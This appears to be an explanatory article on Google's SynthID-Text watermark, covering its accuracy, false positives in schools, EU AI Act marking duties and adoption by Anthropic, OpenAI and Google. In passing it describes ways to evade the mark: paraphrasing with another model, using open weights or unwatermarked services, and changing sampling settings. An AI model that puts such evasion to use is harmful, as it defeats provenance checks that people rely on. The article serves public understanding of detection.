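SynthID-Text can only detect text from services that use it, and detection requires access to the right key. Text without the watermark may come from a person or from any other model. If every company had its own watermark, a school would have to run every company's detector, which would raise the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, a human-written essay would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged at least once. Possible remedies are a shared standard, stricter thresholds, and other detection methods for unwatermarked text.

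Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with their own software. The watermark is part of the sampling software, not the weights, so the developer can't make users apply it, and Dathathri and colleagues offer no solution to this problem.

Training on watermarked text can carry a trace of the watermark into a new model. Meta's researchers trained a small model on watermarked maths solutions and then detected the pattern in its predictions by pooling more than a million tokens. This worked for both SynthID-Text and their own watermark. The method could help a company show that a rival had trained on its outputs, but it wouldn't work on a single essay.

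### Criticism of the detector and the layers

In *TextSeal*, Meta's researchers report that the Bayesian score performed much worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, and that they couldn't reproduce results comparable to the original ones from the published description. Although they have a competing product, they are right that no theory provides a threshold for a learned score that guarantees, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents.

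Dathathri and colleagues set their threshold by experiment, using 10,000 human answers from ELI5. This works well for a false-positive rate of 1%, because about 100 answers lie above the threshold. For a rate of one in 10,000, the threshold would depend on a single answer. It would also apply only to writing similar to ELI5 answers. Park and colleagues got almost the same results when they repeated their tests against human news and encyclopedia texts, but they still warn that other human writing needs its own calibration.

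SynthID-Text's untrained scores avoid much of this problem, since their behaviour on unmarked text follows from the coin-flip g-values. But a given key always assigns the same g-values to the same phrase, so common phrases can push the scores of unmarked texts up or down. Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys for each method and chose one that behaved well on unmarked text. They then checked the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

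*More Haste, Less Speed* also criticizes the use of 30 watermarking layers, because later layers have less entropy available and the last few add almost nothing. With 250 tokens and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector found 88.2% of a Llama model's watermarked texts when the watermark used 20 layers, 88.6% with 25 and 88.4% with 30. For a Mistral model, detection fell from 85.5% with 25 layers to 83.2% with 30.

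The proposed remedy weakens every layer by blending its output with its input in a ratio of 80 to 20. The watermark stays non-distortionary, and detection with 30 layers rises to 90.5% for Llama and 87.4% for Mistral. The tests counted all layers equally, which is the least favourable way to treat the late ones, so a weighted score would probably gain less from the remedy. The criticism concerns only the watermark's tuning, and these few percentage points matter less than whether the text is a story or code.

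### What a 1% false-positive rate means for a school

Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of which students copied unedited from a chatbot that watermarks its text. A detector that finds 95% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate would flag 950 of these and 90 of the 9,000 honest essays, so about one accusation in twelve would be false. If students had copied only 100 essays, the detector would flag 95 of them and 99 honest ones, so just over half of the accused students would be innocent.

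A stricter threshold changes this a great deal. The second setting below uses the 0.01% false-positive rate from *More Haste, Less Speed*, at which the detector found about 88% of the Llama texts:

| Chatbot essays among 10,000 | False-positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
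| 1,000 | 0.01% | 880 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 88 | 1 | 1% |

Srinivasan writes that even a 1% false-positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for education, and the calculation supports this. But 1% is a convention for comparing watermarks, and a school could choose a lower rate, such as 0.01%, if it accepted missing more of the marked essays. Most school essays are also longer than 250 tokens, which would make detection easier. Still, it would be hard to confirm that the rate really is 0.01% for essays by teenagers, who may all quote the same passages from the same book. If a quoted passage happens to score high, it raises the score of every essay that quotes it, so false positives come in groups.

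### Compared with post hoc detectors

Post hoc detectors, which rely on style or statistics to estimate whether text is AI-generated, have the large advantage of needing no cooperation from the company that made the model. They can therefore be tried on text from any source, including open-weight models. Dathathri and colleagues recommend using them alongside watermarks.

Post hoc detectors' errors are harder to control. These detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and some wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A watermark should be much less prone to this, because someone who doesn't know the key can't match it through style. Dathathri and colleagues also found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, while a post hoc detector did poorly in languages missing from its training data. Post hoc detectors also need regular retraining, since the differences they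 look for may shrink as models write more like people.

A watermark flag is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose half of all AI-written essays come from services whose watermark the school can check, and the detector finds 95% of those at a 1% false-positive rate. A flag then multiplies the odds that AI wrote an essay by about 48, while the absence of a flag only cuts them roughly in half. A post hoc detector could add some evidence about the unflagged essays, but the school would then also be responsible for that detector's false accusations.

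## What has Dathathri said about provenance, and who uses the method?

Dathathri has said very little in public about provenance, meaning where content came from and what produced it. His only easily traced appearance is an online talk, *SynthID-Text*, which he gave in early 2025 for BuzzRobot, a community that hosts talks by AI researchers. It drew 138 people on Zoom. The host wrote BuzzRobot's notice for the talk, which advertised technical details and insights from the Gemini experiment. The notice's first sentence matches the opening of the *Nature* abstract word for word. The host also wrote the warning in BuzzRobot's newsletter that bad actors could use AI text to harm "the entire Internet ecosystem." Dathathri may have said more in the talk, but no recording of it or interview with him is easy to find.

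When Google released the watermark in October 2024, most of the press quotations came from Pushmeet Kohli, the Google DeepMind vice president who led the project with Dathathri. Abigail See, the paper's second author, has given a talk on the method. In her abstract, on a University of Edinburgh page, she mentions that watermarks can also be used to improve the training of future AI models.

### The position he signed

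The best guide to Dathathri's views is therefore the *Nature* paper, although he wrote it with 23 co-authors. Dathathri and colleagues argue that using language models safely depends on being able to identify their text, and that every method of doing so has drawbacks. A company could store everything its model writes and search for matches, but it would then have to keep all its users' conversations. Software could swap synonyms or insert special characters into finished text to mark it, but readers may notice. Post hoc detectors are unreliable. A watermark works only if the company that runs the model applies it.

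Dathathri and colleagues conclude that watermarks complement other methods of identifying AI text and are not "a complete solution". Companies that run language models would have to coordinate to achieve wide coverage, because anyone who wants unmarked text can switch to a service that doesn't use watermarks.

Dathathri's team takes a modest position. It claims to have shown that watermarking is practical for a chatbot with millions of users, and calls this a milestone for accountable use of AI. The team's discussion doesn't cover whether governments should require watermarks, who should have access to detectors or what a school should do with a positive result. Google has since made statements on such questions, but they are the company's rather than Dathathri's own.

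### The open release

Making the method freely available is one way to encourage coordination. In May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to release a research paper and open-source code that summer, and it released both in October.

The code on GitHub has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use and change it, including in commercial products. It is a reference implementation for repeating the experiments or adapting the method to other software, and its documentation says it is "not intended for production use". For real products, Google offered a version in Hugging Face's Transformers software library.

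A developer who uses the Transformers version supplies a list of secret random numbers, one for each layer of the tournament, and chooses how many tokens are in each scored sequence. The documentation recommends 20 to 30 numbers and sequences of five tokens. The library then watermarks the model's output. The release also includes detectors, but developers have to train the Bayesian one themselves.

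Publishing all this doesn't reveal Gemini's watermark, because only the key has to stay secret. Someone who runs the published detector on a Gemini answer with a different key will find that about half the g-values are 1, as in unmarked text. Guessing a long enough key is infeasible. A 128-bit key, a common length in cryptography, has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values.

Attackers can still try to learn the pattern from large numbers of marked texts, and the published code shows them what kind of pattern to look for. But outsiders have been able to test SynthID-Text independently largely because Google published the method.

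*Nature* published an editorial in the same week, *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*, which lists misuses of language models from academic plagiarism to mass-produced misinformation. SynthID-Text isn't watertight, and Dathathri and colleagues write that no method of detecting AI text is foolproof. A watermark can still be useful because it can identify a lot of text that people copy from a chatbot without much thought, though an organised disinformation campaign could evade it.

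### The European marking duty

The open release made watermarking easier, but no company had to do it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format that makes it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but Article 50 doesn't prescribe a particular technique.

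Systems already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt, although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

A Code of Practice gives the details. Six independent experts drafted it in consultation with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The first section covers marking and detection by providers. The second covers visible labelling, by organisations that use AI systems, of deepfakes and of AI text on matters of public interest. Text needs no such label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

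Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 are legally binding. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply. Other companies must show that their own measures are adequate, and the authorities will assess these case by case.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By 18 November, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. The total is a poor guide to how much AI text carries a mark, since the signatories also include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. It matters more which large model developers have signed. Amazon, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek are not on the list, though the law still applies to them if they offer AI systems in the EU.

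Search Engine Journal reports that the Code doesn't require a watermark in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. That is about 150 English words, so many product reviews and social media posts are exempt.

### Claude adopts the method

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says it is doing this to comply with the AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Search Engine Journal, citing a Forbes report, says users can't opt out.

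Anthropic is fairly open about the limits of its detector, which estimates how likely it is that Claude wrote at least part of a text. The detector can't confirm that a person wrote something or recognise text from other AI models, even those with their own watermarks. The watermark contains no information about the user. Like SynthID-Text, it is weak on short or predictable text, including most code.

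Anthropic also concedes that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote it, but text rewritten by another language model is still AI-generated, even though it no longer carries Claude's watermark.

The main dispute is about editing. Axios objected in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that communications teams often use Claude only to clean up, translate or format human-drafted press releases, which could then carry an AI signature. Anthropic replies that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, so light proofreading leaves little or no trace. But it accepts that the mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

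A rough calculation shows how much the kind of editing matters. Suppose a press release written entirely by Claude would score six standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The detector flags any text that scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above that average, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

| What Claude did | Share of words Claude chose | Expected score, in standard deviations | Chance of a flag |
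|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 1% |
| Proofreading | 5% | 0.3 | 2% |
| Heavy editing | 50% | 3 | 75% |
| Translation | 100% | 6 | over 99% |

The objection is therefore weak for proofreading but strong for translation, where Claude may have written every word of a text whose ideas all came from a person. People who write in their own language and have Claude translate it are particularly at risk if a school or employer treats the mark as proof that they didn't do the work.

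In an IBM article, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) argues against the fear that the watermark will be a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI. He suggests that the strength of the watermark may indicate how much Claude contributed. This is only a rough measure, because a predictable text written entirely by Claude can get the same score as a more varied text that is half human-written.

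### Which Claude models carry the mark

By 3 December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks in the company's own products, from the old Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2. The watermark also covers Claude models that customers use through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, though some of the oldest models may be exceptions. In early November, the list still showed no text watermark for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so the company added them shortly before or around the EU deadline.

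Developers may easily make the watermark less reliable in six of the older models by changing the temperature, top-k or top-p setting. SynthID-Text as published works at any temperature above zero, so the problem may lie in how Anthropic added it to these models.

Anthropic promised a detection tool in August, and it is now in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that must check their own output. Individuals cannot apply, so a university could test a student's essay for Claude's watermark, but the student could not repeat the test.

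### Content credentials for files

Claude marks files differently, by attaching a Content Credential when it creates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image. The credential is a signed note in the file's metadata recording that Claude made or processed it. The format is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. Anyone can check a file for Claude's credential with a free online tool.

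A valid digital signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score, which is only probabilistic. Metadata can also hold more information about a file's history, as OpenAI notes in its guidance on images. But a screenshot or a change of format can remove metadata, and copying text out of a document leaves it behind. A text watermark stays with copied text because it is in the words themselves.

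### OpenAI chose its own text watermark

OpenAI also uses C2PA credentials, along with Google's SynthID watermarks for images and audio, according to its customer guide *EU AI Act*. For text, OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain.

In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. It planned to start watermarking within weeks, beginning with EU users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Developers using its API could already opt in. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI evidently could limit the watermark by region.

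OpenAI says that in its own comparison, textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches such as SynthID-Text, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) relays from The Verge. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

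He, Shang and colleagues measured a much smaller loss for SynthID-Text after somewhat lighter edits. But they used open models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a watermark easier to detect, so the two results don't show which method is more robust.

### Google's public detector leaves out text

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, describes the site as an easy way to check whether online content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, the site detects SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

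The website accepts images, video and audio, but not text. An earlier version, which Kohli introduced in *SynthID Detector* (2025), had a text option, but Google limited that version to selected testers. In late 2025, Google DeepMind still invited users on its *SynthID* page to upload a "text snippet".

Text is harder to watermark than images. Software can slightly alter a huge number of pixels in an image, but there are few ways to change a text without changing its meaning, as Axios noted in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). A public text detector would also let people edit a passage until the mark disappeared, and false positives could lead to accusations against people who wrote the text themselves. These are plausible reasons for keeping text out, but they are not Google's stated ones.

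For now, access to text detection at the three companies looks like this:

| Company | Text watermark | Where it applies | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app, website and API | No public tool |
| Anthropic | Version of SynthID-Text with its own key | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | textGrain | EU users first; optional in the API | Researchers first |

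This is awkward for small companies that build on these models. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked whether Gemini's text already carries the mark that EU law requires. Someone, apparently from Google staff, replied that it doesn't, but later posted a correction saying that text from the Gemini API does carry a SynthID watermark, as does text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two Google developer tools.

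Another developer in the thread pointed out that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies can rely on the marking in someone else's model only if detection is available too. The latest answer from Google's side was that no public tool can check text from its hosted models. The open-source detector works only for developers who run a model themselves with their own keys. Google is developing text support for a detection service on Google Cloud, but has given no release date.
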